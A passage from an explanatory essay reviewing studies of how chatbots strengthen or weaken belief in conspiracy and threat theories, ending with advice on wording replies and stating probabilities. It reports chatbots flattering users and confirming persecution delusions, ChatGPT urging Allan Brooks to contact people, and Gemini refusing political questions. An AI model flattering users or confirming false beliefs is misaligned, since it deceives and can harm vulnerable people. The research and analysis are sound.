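Study 4 also asked participants to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and say how likely they were to share it. When a chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for it, that share rose by only about 9 points, and neither increase was quite statistically significant. People may adopt a new suspicion more readily than they spread it. However, the posts were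 hypothetical, whereas Brooks's chatbot urged him to contact people and drafted the messages for him.

### Correcting the false belief

Costello and colleagues corrected the misinformation before participants left. Those who had talked to a chatbot arguing for the theory read a notice saying that it might have lied to them, then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the whole transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. In Study 1, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In Study 2, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level. The participant who had become 99% confident about the chemicals finished at 10%.

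This is encouraging, but the beliefs were only minutes old, and the participants had just learned that the chatbot's task had been to persuade them. Outside a study, a user whose false belief a chatbot keeps reinforcing gets no such notice and may have spent weeks acting on the belief. Dialogues with people who already firmly believe a conspiracy theory are a harder test of whether a chatbot can correct false beliefs.

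### What happens in real conversations

Nobody instructed ChatGPT to persuade Brooks. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines what chatbots do without such instructions, using the logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Some of the logs came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for which Brooks now works. The logs contained 391,562 messages in total, too many to read closely, so the researchers had a language model label each message using a list of 28 features.

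The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or what the user was saying in 37.5% of their messages. One chatbot predicted that a user would be interviewed, monitored "a little" and eventually trusted, which closely resembles what ChatGPT told Brooks. Three of the 19 users felt watched, and two felt they had to share their discoveries with authorities such as security agencies or the media.

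The percentages are approximate. When the researchers checked a sample of the labels, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. Some of the labels are also debatable signs of sycophancy, such as summarising what the user has just said, which a good listener might also do.

A bigger problem is how the logs were chosen. The users volunteered because they had been harmed, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. Without logs from unharmed users for comparison, the study can't show whether chatbots flatter them just as much. Conversations tended to continue longer after a message that attributed grand significance to the user. The flattery may have kept people talking, but people already absorbed in a theory may also have drawn more flattery from the chatbot.

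*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) avoided this selection problem by studying 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, and another graded the rest for their potential to distort the user's view of reality. The grade was "severe" if Claude had confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information. About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) received that grade. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would produce 76,000 severe cases.

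Some of the severe cases resembled the Brooks transcript. Over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, Claude agreed with users that they were being watched or persecuted, using phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The evidence consisted of technical glitches, coincidences of timing and other ordinary events. Users asked "am I crazy?" and treated each confirmation as proof. Across the moderate and severe cases, Claude most often distorted reality by validating what the user already believed, and much less often by inventing information. The distortion usually grew as the conversation went on.

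The figure of 1 in 1,300 is a share of all conversations, about 40% of which were about software development. It does not measure the failure rate that matters here, which is how often Claude confirmed a delusional belief when a user presented one. Suppose, for illustration, that users presented such beliefs in one conversation in 500. If all the severe cases were confirmations of those beliefs, Claude would have confirmed them 38% of the time. Sharma and colleagues do not report how often users presented delusional beliefs, so the true failure rate could be much higher or lower.

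A severe grade also measures only potential harm. The researchers looked separately for signs that users had adopted a distorted belief, such as saying "you've opened my eyes" or acting on the belief, and found them in 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100. Some users had ended relationships or prepared public announcements. Most showed no regret. The researchers think the true rate is higher, because people who change their minds or come to harm may not return to tell the chatbot.

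Even these cases do not prove that Claude caused the beliefs, because a transcript does not show what the user believed beforehand. Some people probably arrived with a fully formed theory and would have kept it whatever Claude said. To measure the effect of ordinary agreement, researchers would have to randomly assign people to more and less agreeable versions of the same assistant and follow them for weeks, which none of these studies did. The experiments by Costello and colleagues do show causation, but only for short conversations with chatbots instructed to persuade.

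Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average. In a separate test, a model of the kind used to score replies during training sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential for distortion, although its developers had built it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

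## How counter-evidence lowers belief in a conspiracy theory

Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs. The best evidence comes from experiments with *debunking dialogues*, in which a chatbot uses counter-evidence to answer a person's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory. Participants chose theories about secret plots, so applying the results to other kinds of threat theories requires extrapolation.

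### How a debunking dialogue works

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) introduced the five-step procedure, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

1. The participant describes a conspiracy theory they find credible, and then the evidence or experiences that led them to believe it.
2. The model restates the theory in one sentence.
3. The participant rates their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers analyse only people who give it at least 50, which means "uncertain".
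4. The participant and the model exchange three rounds of messages. The model has the participant's reasons and rating, and instructions to persuade them that the theory is unsupported.
5. The participant rates the same sentence again.

A control group talks to the chatbot about an unrelated topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. This comparison matters because people who rate their belief very high once tend to rate it slightly lower the next time, even if nobody has argued with them.

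The 2024 study analysed 2,190 believers in two experiments. Among those who had a debunking conversation, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. In both experiments, their belief ended about 20% below its starting level. The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average. The researchers followed up with participants from the first experiment after ten days and again after two months, and found no significant rebound. Belief in 15 well-known theories that the conversations had not covered also fell, by about 3 points.

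Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier corrections of conspiracy theories had failed because they were generic. Many psychologists had instead expected facts to achieve very little, because they thought that conspiracy theories satisfy a need for control, certainty or a sense of being special, and that believers ignore whatever threatens that. Generic corrections can miss their target because believers in the same theory often have different reasons for it. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues heard from 112 people who believed in a plot to replace white Christians with other groups. Of the claims these people made in support of it, 60% were each made by only one person, so a standard leaflet could not have answered most of them. In MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024), Pennycook says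 that evidence matters "so long as it is actually related to people's beliefs".

A professional fact-checker assessed 128 claims the chatbot made in a set of example conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. The claims were assessed individually, so the check would not have shown whether the chatbot left out relevant facts.

About 1.2% of participants, or roughly 26 people, named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control experiments. The chatbot had instructions to argue against these beliefs too, but belief in them did not fall significantly. It rose by an estimated 6.5 points relative to the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. This differed significantly from the result for false theories, which is encouraging, but so few people provide little evidence of how often a chatbot with these instructions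 would talk someone out of a true belief.

### A correction and some replications

In June 2026, the journal *Science* flagged the 2024 study (Retraction Watch, 2026). Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the published analysis had not applied the screening criteria as the paper described, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers sent the journal a corrected analysis and report that its results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The journal was evaluating the corrected analysis when it published the notice.

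The exact figures from 2024 may therefore change, but the main result does not depend on that dataset alone. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two experiments at Dartmouth College. Their independence makes these experiments especially useful, because members of the original team ran most of the larger follow-up studies.

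Other experiments changed what participants believed about the chatbot. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the dialogues still lowered belief when people thought they were talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0, concluded that the dialogues work despite, not because of, people seeing the chatbot as an AI.

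### Which part of the conversation matters

An AI that debunks a conspiracy theory in conversation presents evidence, but it is also polite, seems neutral, writes long replies and answers every objection. Any of these features could explain why belief falls. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 American believers that removed the features one at a time, the first using GPT-4 and the second GPT-5.2.

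| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment (1,290 people)** | | |
| Standard dialogue | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Inform only | The chatbot's task was to give accurate information, with no instruction to persuade | 11.6 |
| Short replies | The chatbot wrote about half as much | 13.8 |
| Aim disclosed | Participants knew that the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
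| Debate | Participants expected a debate in which each side tried to persuade the other | 11.9 |
| General summary | The sentence that participants rated left out their own evidence | 13.3 |
| Early rating | Participants gave their first rating before writing out their evidence | 10.3 |
| No facts | The chatbot had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment (903 people)** | | |
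| Standard dialogue | Nothing | 14.6 |
| Single message | Participants read one tailored message and could not reply | 11.8 |
| Control | The conversation was about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Only the version without facts did clearly worse than the standard dialogue. Its instructions ruled out counter-evidence, alternative explanations and critical thinking, though the chatbot could still say it thought the theory was false. The chatbot used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling instead. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked participants to think about people affected by the events, such as 9/11 victims. These conversations averaged fewer than one specific factual claim, compared with about 13 in the other versions. A typical claim was that a rod along the top edge of the flag on the Moon held it out. Because the instructions removed reasoning along with facts, the experiment can't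 show how much each contributes.

In the inform-only version, the chatbot lowered belief without being instructed to persuade. It was told to describe the main evidence, explain which claims were true or false and address whatever the participant had raised. These instructions were not completely neutral, because they still called the belief a conspiracy theory. The chatbot also put much less effort into building rapport, with no detectable loss of effect. In the first experiment, belief fell more in conversations where the chatbot gave more facts and cited sources more, but not in those where it built more rapport. Warmth may still help in ways the experiment did not measure, for instance by keeping a frightened person from leaving the conversation.

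Telling participants that the AI's goal was to change their minds did not detectably weaken the effect, and neither did presenting the conversation as a debate. This suggests that people weren't simply deferring to a machine they saw as neutral. Trust in AI matters somewhat. When the researchers pooled data from three experiments, participants who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but even those with fairly low trust lowered their ratings by 10.7 points more than the control group.

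The short replies were meant to test whether the chatbot was overwhelming people with text. Halving the length, from about 1,200 words per conversation to 600, removed only a third of the factual claims, and belief fell at least as much as with longer replies.

Two of the versions tested how belief was measured. Suppose the user with the strange router logs rated the sentence "an uncontrolled AI is in my house, as my router logs show". After learning about malware, the user might rate it lower because the logs no longer seem relevant, while remaining just as sure about the AI. The general summary prevents this by leaving the participant's evidence out of the sentence, and belief in the theory still fell by 13.3 points. The early rating tested whether writing out the evidence first distorts the starting rating, and it made no detectable difference either.

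The single message had an estimated 79% of the standard dialogue's effect relative to the control group, so most of the change does not require back-and-forth. This suggests that an assistant's first substantive reply matters a great deal, provided the user has already explained their reasons, as everyone in the experiment had.

A version with no detectable loss may still have been less effective. In the first experiment, each comparison with the standard dialogue had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the whole effect. The results are compatible with disclosure reducing the effect by as much as 6 points or increasing it slightly. Costello and colleagues calculate that each version except the one without facts had at least a 97% probability of keeping half or more of the standard effect. Developers can conclude that none of these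 features is essential, but some could still make a moderate difference. The estimate for the single message is also uncertain, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%.

### What an average fall amounts to

In the first of these experiments, the standard dialogue lowered the average rating from 80.5 to 69.6, so the average participant still thought the theory was more likely to be true than false. Of those who began above the midpoint of the scale, 16.5% ended below it. In the second experiment, 23.1% did, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

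In the first experiment, 1,058 participants explained their reaction to the chatbot, not counting those who used the version without facts. Of these, 474 (45%) had kept their belief rating the same or raised it. Their complaints included a lack of depth, insufficient evidence and bias. Those whose belief had fallen mostly credited the facts and logic, and far fewer mentioned the chatbot's expertise or trustworthiness.

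The size of the change is easier to judge in odds. Suppose the user with the router logs is 80.5% sure that an uncontrolled AI is at work, and a conversation lowers this to 69.6%. The odds drop from about 4.1 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1, so the conversation had the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.55. Lowering the user's belief from 80.5% to the earlier estimate of 0.02% would take a likelihood ratio of about 1 in 20,000.

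The user's decisions might not change either. In the earlier example, leaving home was worthwhile only if the probability of the threat was above 50%, and this user would have been above that both before and after the conversation. The comparison is rough because people rarely treat a slider as an exact probability, but an average success in these experiments would leave a frightened user far from a sensible estimate.

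### Theories about events only days old

A chatbot discussing moon-landing conspiracy theories can draw on decades of published rebuttals. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested debunking dialogues about two recent events, before many such rebuttals existed. The first experiment started three days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives, and included 472 people with conspiratorial views of the shooting. The second included 1,042 people with conspiratorial views of the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. It took place six to eight days after the killing, when somewhat more was known.

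Half of the participants had a debunking dialogue of at least five rounds with a version of Google's Gemini. A quarter discussed cats and dogs with it, and the other quarter read a list of 15 checked facts about the event, with citations from news organisations.

The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 7.0 points more than the unrelated conversation in the Trump experiment and by 7.5 points more in the Kirk experiment. These effects are roughly half as large as those for older theories. They may be smaller because the researchers included people whose answers a model had classified as only "maybe" conspiratorial, and who were less sure to begin with.

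The dialogue lowered belief by 5.6 points more than the list of facts for Trump and 6.5 points more for Kirk. The list alone lowered belief by only about 1 point. This supports the idea that facts have to address a person's own reasons, though the dialogue also differed from the list in other ways, such as length. The Trump comparison is less certain because 32 people quit during the debunking dialogue, compared with only 3 in the other two groups combined. The main analysis assumed that those who quit had not changed their minds. Under a harsher assumption, the researchers could not rule out that the dialogue was no better than the list.

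Because few facts were available about the man who shot at Trump, Gemini relied less on evidence than chatbots had when discussing older theories. It emphasized more how much was still unknown, asked more open questions and urged people to use reliable sources. In one reply, it distinguished "the absence of complete transparency" from a deliberate cover-up. When discussing Kirk's killing, it argued much as chatbots do about older theories, but put somewhat more emphasis on the harm that conspiracy theories cause. The researchers did not assign these approaches at random, so they can't tell which of them worked.

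They also measured whether belief fell, not whether it became more accurate. Three days after a shooting, investigators have had little time to look for accomplices, so a lack of evidence for accomplices is only weak evidence that there were none. A fall of 7 points could be too large or too small given what anyone knew then. Trust in the official explanation did not rise after the Trump dialogues, perhaps because officials had explained very little by that point.

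In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, Gemini wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered. Seven of these people held conspiratorial views of the murder. The researchers kept these conversations in their analysis, but excluding them did not substantively change the immediate results.

The longer-term results were mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, another gunman hid on Trump's property and was later charged with attempted assassination. People who had taken part in the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of believing that the truth about this second incident would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked about an attack on a church in Michigan and found no such effect. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower a month after the debunking dialogue, but that difference shrank and was no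 longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up.

### Beliefs tied to identity and community

In Nautilus, the Princeton cognitive scientist Kerem Oktar raises the problem of "functional beliefs", such as those that tie people to their community. If giving up a theory would mean losing friends, a person may keep it even when they cannot answer the counter-evidence.

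Rabb and colleagues tested a difficult case, antisemitic conspiracy theories, with 1,224 Americans who endorsed them. Some discussed their belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to debunk it. Others discussed working from home, and a third group read only a notice calling their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory. The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated conversation and by 9.3 points more than the notice.

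The notice alone therefore lowered belief by about 4 points, close to the drop GPT-4 produced without facts in *Just the Facts*. In both cases, people learned that someone thought their belief was false or harmful, but got no reason to change their minds. An assistant that only labels a message a conspiracy theory will probably lower belief by about that much at most.

The dialogue was less effective for people who held the most antisemitic beliefs overall. Among those who took part in it, average belief fell from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 after it, then rose to 70.3 about five weeks later. The control group's ratings had fallen in the meantime, so Rabb and colleagues estimate that only about half of the original effect remained. The effect was less durable than in the 2024 study. Attitudes towards Jews did not improve overall, but they did among the 266 people who started with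 an unfavourable view.

*Just the Facts* offers a more direct test of Oktar's concern, because participants in its second experiment said how many people close to them shared their belief. Among the quarter with the most support from friends and family, the standard dialogue lowered belief by 7.3 points more than the control conversation, compared with 13.1 points across all participants, though the trend was not statistically reliable. Similarly, in the 2024 study the effect was about 6 points for people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview. Social ties and personal importance may well make a belief harder to change, but the dialogues still lowered belief on average in both of these groups.

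### From survey takers to a frightened user

The participants in these studies were mostly Americans who take online surveys for money. They had to pass attention checks, and in several studies they also had to write coherently to be admitted. A user who has not slept for three days might fail both tests. The studies may therefore have screened out the people who most need a good reply, so we can't assume that the results apply to them.

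Evidence from people who sought out a debunking chatbot is hard to interpret. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) examined visitors to a public version that the researchers had put online. Most of the 30,000 or more visitors left without finishing. Among those who finished and shared their data, 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. The most common single result was complete certainty both before and after. There was no control group, and some visitors were probably joking or clicking through, so the 17% can't be read as a rate of harm. The visitors were also unusually well educated, and two-thirds of them leaned towards the Democratic Party.

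The topics also differ. Visitors to that site most often named 9/11, the assassination of John F. Kennedy, COVID-19 and the moon landings. Thousands of people have investigated each of these, and a model learns their findings in training. But nobody has published a rebuttal of the claim that an AI is sending messages through one particular router.

An assistant can still offer general evidence, such as how common malware is. The specific evidence that would settle the matter, such as last month's log or the result of a malware scan, has to come from the user's home. Collecting it takes hours or days, too long for an eight-minute conversation. Even in the Trump experiment, the closest available comparison, the researchers could compile 15 established facts about the event.

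A user may also have heard counterarguments before and rejected them. In *Just the Facts*, hearing counterarguments beforehand did not weaken the dialogue's effect, but people who had found them unconvincing changed their minds less. Someone whose previous chatbot explained away every doubt, as ChatGPT did for Allan Brooks, would probably be in that group.

Changing one belief may not help a person judge the next one. A user who accepts that malware explains the router's behaviour may return a week later with a similar fear about a flickering screen. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) concluded that such conversations do not build lasting skill at telling true claims from false ones. People can become more sceptical of everything without getting better at this, so the general fall in conspiracy belief after the 2024 dialogues is consistent with that conclusion.

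It is also unclear how much a lower belief rating would change what a frightened person does. After the dialogues in the second 2024 experiment, people said they were more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory, but their intention to join a protest supporting it did not change significantly. These stated intentions are weak evidence of whether someone would cancel a plan to withdraw their savings.

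The largest gap concerns real threats. Researchers told the chatbot in advance which conclusion to argue for, and this rarely caused a problem because almost all the theories were false. The same method can raise belief in a false theory when the instructions are reversed. When Dollman tried the public chatbot on the disputed theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, it argued against that too. If the power company employee with malicious code on a control system talked to a chatbot with the original instructions, it would look for the best evidence that no attack was under way.

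## Writing the reply

Unlike the chatbots in the debunking dialogues, an assistant answering a stranger has to judge for itself how likely the threat is before it writes a reply. Even if its estimate is good, the user may stop reading because the reply mocks them, or may not learn how likely the threat is because the reply is kind but vague.

### Five ways to respond

The assistant can agree with the user, refuse to discuss the theory, present both sides, rebut the theory, or assess the evidence with the user.

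Agreeing is sometimes correct. A user who wrote on 22 July 2026 that OpenAI's models had broken into another company was right, and an assistant should have said so plainly. Agreement also keeps people talking. Participants in the experiments by Costello and colleagues found the chatbot that argued for their theory more collaborative. But a user who writes "Tell me I'm right" can't tell whether the assistant agrees because the evidence supports them or because they asked it to.

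In *Just Asking Questions* (2025), FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues audited how chatbots handle questions about conspiracy theories. In November 2024 they put the same scripted questions to ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4 Mini, Microsoft Copilot, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Perplexity, and Grok-2 Mini in both its ordinary mode and its joking "Fun Mode". Five of the nine theories covered were old: chemtrails, the assassination of John F. Kennedy, 9/11 as an inside job, Barack Obama's birthplace, and a plot to replace white populations. Four were new that autumn: that Democrats controlled Hurricane Milton, that Haitian immigrants were eating pets, that Donald Trump staged the attempt on his own life, and that Trump or his advisers rigged the 2024 election.

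The researchers wrote the questions as a "casually curious" person might after seeing a rumour. Some were neutral, and others, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?", assumed the theory was true. Coders then checked each reply for ten features, including whether it countered the theory with facts, avoided the question or showed empathy.

Most replies described the theory, called it a conspiracy theory and offered some facts against it. Leading questions did not produce more agreement. Chatbots countered the theory in 78% of replies to leading questions and 73% of replies to neutral ones. This is mildly reassuring about sycophancy, but each question got only one reply, and the scripted users were never frightened and never argued back. The models are also two years old, so the audit is more useful for its examples of mistakes than for ranking companies.

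Gemini was the chatbot that refused, answering 36 questions, mostly on political topics, with a stock reply like "I can't help with that right now". That is roughly two in five of its questions, assuming about 90 per chatbot, an estimate based on the coders' 10% reliability sample of 63 replies.

There is a case for refusing, since a refusal can't spread a falsehood and few facts are settled in the week of an election. As FitzGerald and colleagues note, a refusal might also discourage someone from pursuing the subject, or it might send them to Grok. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) rejected refusing to discuss polarising topics, calling it a form of agenda because it implicitly endorses the status quo. When the topic is a threat theory, a refusal also has a practical drawback, because neither the frightened user nor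 the power company employee with malicious code learns anything, and both may suspect that the assistant is hiding something.

Grok tended to present both sides. When asked whether Trump had rigged the election, its Fun Mode replied that "where there's smoke, there could be fire". It said it had debunked the theory that 9/11 was an inside job, then listed websites that promote the theory. Nearly all the chatbots did something similar with the Kennedy assassination. One ChatGPT reply mentioned the CIA in its first sentence, before naming Lee Harvey Oswald.

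A balanced reply is right when the evidence is balanced, and FitzGerald and colleagues concede that the Kennedy case still has open questions. They nevertheless classify a noncommittal reply as potentially harmful, which makes more sense for chemtrails than for a shooting that investigators are still examining. When there is little evidence for a dramatic threat, a balanced reply badly misstates the odds. Giving equal space to an escaped AI and ordinary malware suggests that each has about a 50% chance, which is 2,500 times the earlier estimate of 0.02% for the AI.

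Perplexity rebutted most consistently, with facts and reputable sources. When a question implied that someone had ordered the Secret Service to let the attack on Trump happen, it said "I must firmly correct a misconception in your query" and explained the security failures. Facts do most of the work in lowering false beliefs, so rebuttal has good evidence behind it. Disapproval alone has much less. The coders found that the theories about white replacement and Haitian immigrants drew the most open disapproval, but that chatbots less often pointed to sources when answering them. (Disapproval was also the feature on which the coders agreed least.)

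Critics of rebuttal often worry about backfire, in which a correction strengthens the belief it targets. FitzGerald and colleagues call this effect well established in one passage and disputed in another. The debunking dialogues lowered belief on average, so rebutting a true claim is probably a bigger danger than backfire. ChatGPT firmly denied a real event when it said "That didn't happen" about the capture of Nicolás Maduro.

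The audit's main recommendation has this problem. FitzGerald and colleagues observe that companies seem to have built safeguards topic by topic, and that no list of topics can keep up with new theories. They recommend instead that chatbots recognise conspiracist styles of questioning on any subject and respond with firmly anti-conspiracist messaging. This approach would cover new theories, but chatbots following it would also have rebutted anyone who claimed in July that OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages on an obscure German wiki.

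Assessing the evidence together with the user works whether or not the threat is real. The assistant gives its own estimate, explains its reasons, and asks for the observation that would best distinguish between the possible explanations. Often only the user can provide this, because the assistant can't, for example, inspect the user's router. But the assistant can also keep asking questions and never answer, and someone awake at three in the morning doesn't want six questions in reply. Allan Brooks's long collaboration with ChatGPT also felt like joint inquiry to him. The assistant should therefore start with its estimate and ask for at most one or two observations.

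### The order of a good reply

The first user, who described the bank outage, the flashing traffic lights and the talking phone, wrote "Tell me I'm right." The reply should open with the answer, "I don't think you're right about the AI," because a tired reader may not get much further. Another reason to answer first is that a single tailored message had most of the effect of a whole debunking dialogue.

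The exception is immediate danger. If the user smells gas or someone is trying to get into the house, the safety advice comes first.

After giving its answer, the assistant says which of the user's observations it accepts, for example, "Your bank did report an outage on Tuesday, and I've no reason to doubt what you saw at the traffic lights." The user is much less likely to mistake this for confirmation of the theory here than in the opening line. It also shows the user that the assistant read the message, which a general lecture on misinformation would not.

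The assistant then gives the most likely explanation and the reason for preferring it. Traffic signals commonly switch to flashing red when their controller detects a fault. Phones start talking when a stray sound triggers their wake-word detection. The three events don't need a single cause, and the assistant should say so.

Fact-checkers sometimes recommend a "truth sandwich", in which the false claim appears only between two statements of fact, to keep readers from remembering the claim but forgetting the correction. In the research that FitzGerald and colleagues review, truth sandwiches corrected beliefs somewhat less well than ordinary fact-checks, though readers were less suspicious of the motives behind them. An assistant can therefore name the theory plainly in its answer.

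The assistant gives its probability after the explanation, because the explanation makes a low figure believable. It then says what evidence would change its estimate. For this user, that might be a statement from the city that someone had broken into the traffic system, along with evidence linking the intruder to the bank. Naming the evidence in advance commits both the assistant and the user to the same standard. If the assistant can't think of any such evidence, it is probably rebutting the theory out of habit.

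The reply ends with one next step proportionate to the probability and the stakes. Here, that could be checking the bank balance. A list of eight precautions would contradict the rest of the reply by suggesting that there is a danger.

All of this fits in about 150 words. In *Just the Facts*, halving the length of the chatbot's replies did not make them detectably less effective, and a frightened person has more to misread in a long answer.

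### Acknowledging fear without endorsing its cause

"You're right to be scared" and "That sounds like a frightening week" both sound kind, but the first implies that there is something to fear. A quick test is whether the sentence would still be true if no AI had escaped. "You haven't slept, and everything seems more threatening when you're exhausted" passes. "Anyone would be frightened, given what's happening" fails because "what's happening" assumes the theory is true.

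FitzGerald and colleagues coded empathy separately because they thought users might take sympathy with a question as endorsement of the theory behind it. The risk is greatest when the reply opens with sympathy and the verdict comes three paragraphs later, so the two should be close together.

A reply can also reassure too much. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec gives the example of a user who has cheated on a partner and asks whether she will ever forgive him. Telling him she surely will violates the spec, because the model would be lying to reduce his anxiety. On the earlier figures, the user with the router logs has about an 80% chance of having malware, so "There's nothing to worry about" would be the same kind of lie. "I don't think you're in danger from an AI, but I do think one of your devices needs a scan" is truer and more useful.

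The assistant should also avoid diagnosing people. Someone can believe a wrong theory without being ill, and most people who have one bad night and a strange router log aren't ill. Replies change when the person shows signs of mania or a fixed delusion, and developers have separate rules for those cases.

### Putting a probability into words

In 1951 a US intelligence estimate warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a historian who helped write it, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. A State Department official told Kent he took the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they meant by it, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

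Kent told this story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), which proposed fixed meanings for a few phrases. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, thought that numbers made judgments look more precise than they were. US intelligence agencies now have a standard scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), issued in 2015.

| Probability | ICD 203 | Kent's nearest phrase |
|---|---|---|
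| 1–5% | Almost no chance, remote | Almost certainly not (2–12%) |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely, highly improbable | None |
| 20–45% | Unlikely, improbable | Probably not (20–40%) |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Chances about even (40–60%) |
| 55–80% | Likely, probable | Probable (63–87%) |
| 80–95% | Very likely, highly probable | None |
| 95–99% | Almost certain, nearly certain | Almost certain (87–99%) |

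Neither scale has a word for a probability of 0.02%. "Very unlikely" is an accurate everyday description of the router theory, but an intelligence officer would take it to mean at least 5%, which is at least 250 times too high. A precaution that makes sense at 5% can be a waste of money at 0.02%.

Official scales also use different phrases for the same probability. An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" under ICD 203, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) would call it "about as likely as not". Ordinary readers' interpretations vary even more. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) showed people in 24 countries sentences from IPCC reports, in which "very unlikely" means a chance below 10%. Readers tended to interpret all such phrases as too close to 50%, so they thought the unlikely events were more likely than the scientists meant. Printing the numerical range next to the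 phrase brought their interpretations closer to the definition.

This is an argument for giving a number, although OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec tells the assistant to express uncertainty in conversational language and to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. That is sensible for most questions, because people rarely need a percentage and a model usually has no basis for a figure as precise as 73%. But the Model Spec also tells the assistant to be more explicit about uncertainty when a mistake could have serious consequences, which is the case with threat theories.

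A bound is often better than a point estimate such as "one in 5,000", which sounds like a measured frequency. For the router logs, "well under 1%" holds for all three priors in the earlier table, so the assistant can say it without knowing which prior is right. When the assistant has no basis even for a bound, as with a cover-up at a company it knows little about, it can make a comparison instead, such as "much less likely than an ordinary software fault". If the user asks for a number, the assistant should give one and say how rough it is.

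ICD 203 also forbids analysts to combine a likelihood with a level of confidence in one sentence, because readers mix them up. "I have low confidence that this is unlikely" could mean that the event is fairly likely, or that it seems unlikely but the evidence is thin. An assistant can put the two in separate sentences: "The chance is well under 1%. I can't say how far under, because nobody has a good count of events like this."

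Assistants should avoid saying "I can't rule it out." That is true of nearly everything, so it doesn't indicate how likely the threat is, and a frightened reader will take it to mean that the assistant is worried too.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI has rewritten its guidance several times. To prevent sycophancy, the October 2025 Model Spec says that the factual content of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. The assistant may sympathise with a user's stance but should not change its own just to agree, and it should be a "firm sounding board" rather than hand out praise. The same version bars white lies and treats withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as lying by omission. It ranks a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong one. By that ranking,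 an assistant should give a hedged answer that is probably right only if the risk of being wrong is low enough, and it should rarely reply "CONFIRMED".

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that a further change on 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. A larger revision followed on 29 October. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the current version organises the guidance around five underlying values, so that models can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. These include honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

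Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the revision also drops most of the style rules. The 2025 advice about percentages may therefore no longer apply. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them philosophically and practically similar. His main new complaint is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what to do in hard cases. Threat theories include many hard cases, such as a true report that sounds delusional.

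OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that users can override only by explicit instruction, so that these defaults don't shift with the mood of a conversation. Taken literally, a frightened user's "Tell me I'm right" is such an instruction. But the 2025 text of the Model Spec allows invented facts when the user has no reasonable expectation of truth, as with made-up statistics for a satirical article. The frightened user does expect the truth, so obeying the instruction would deceive them.

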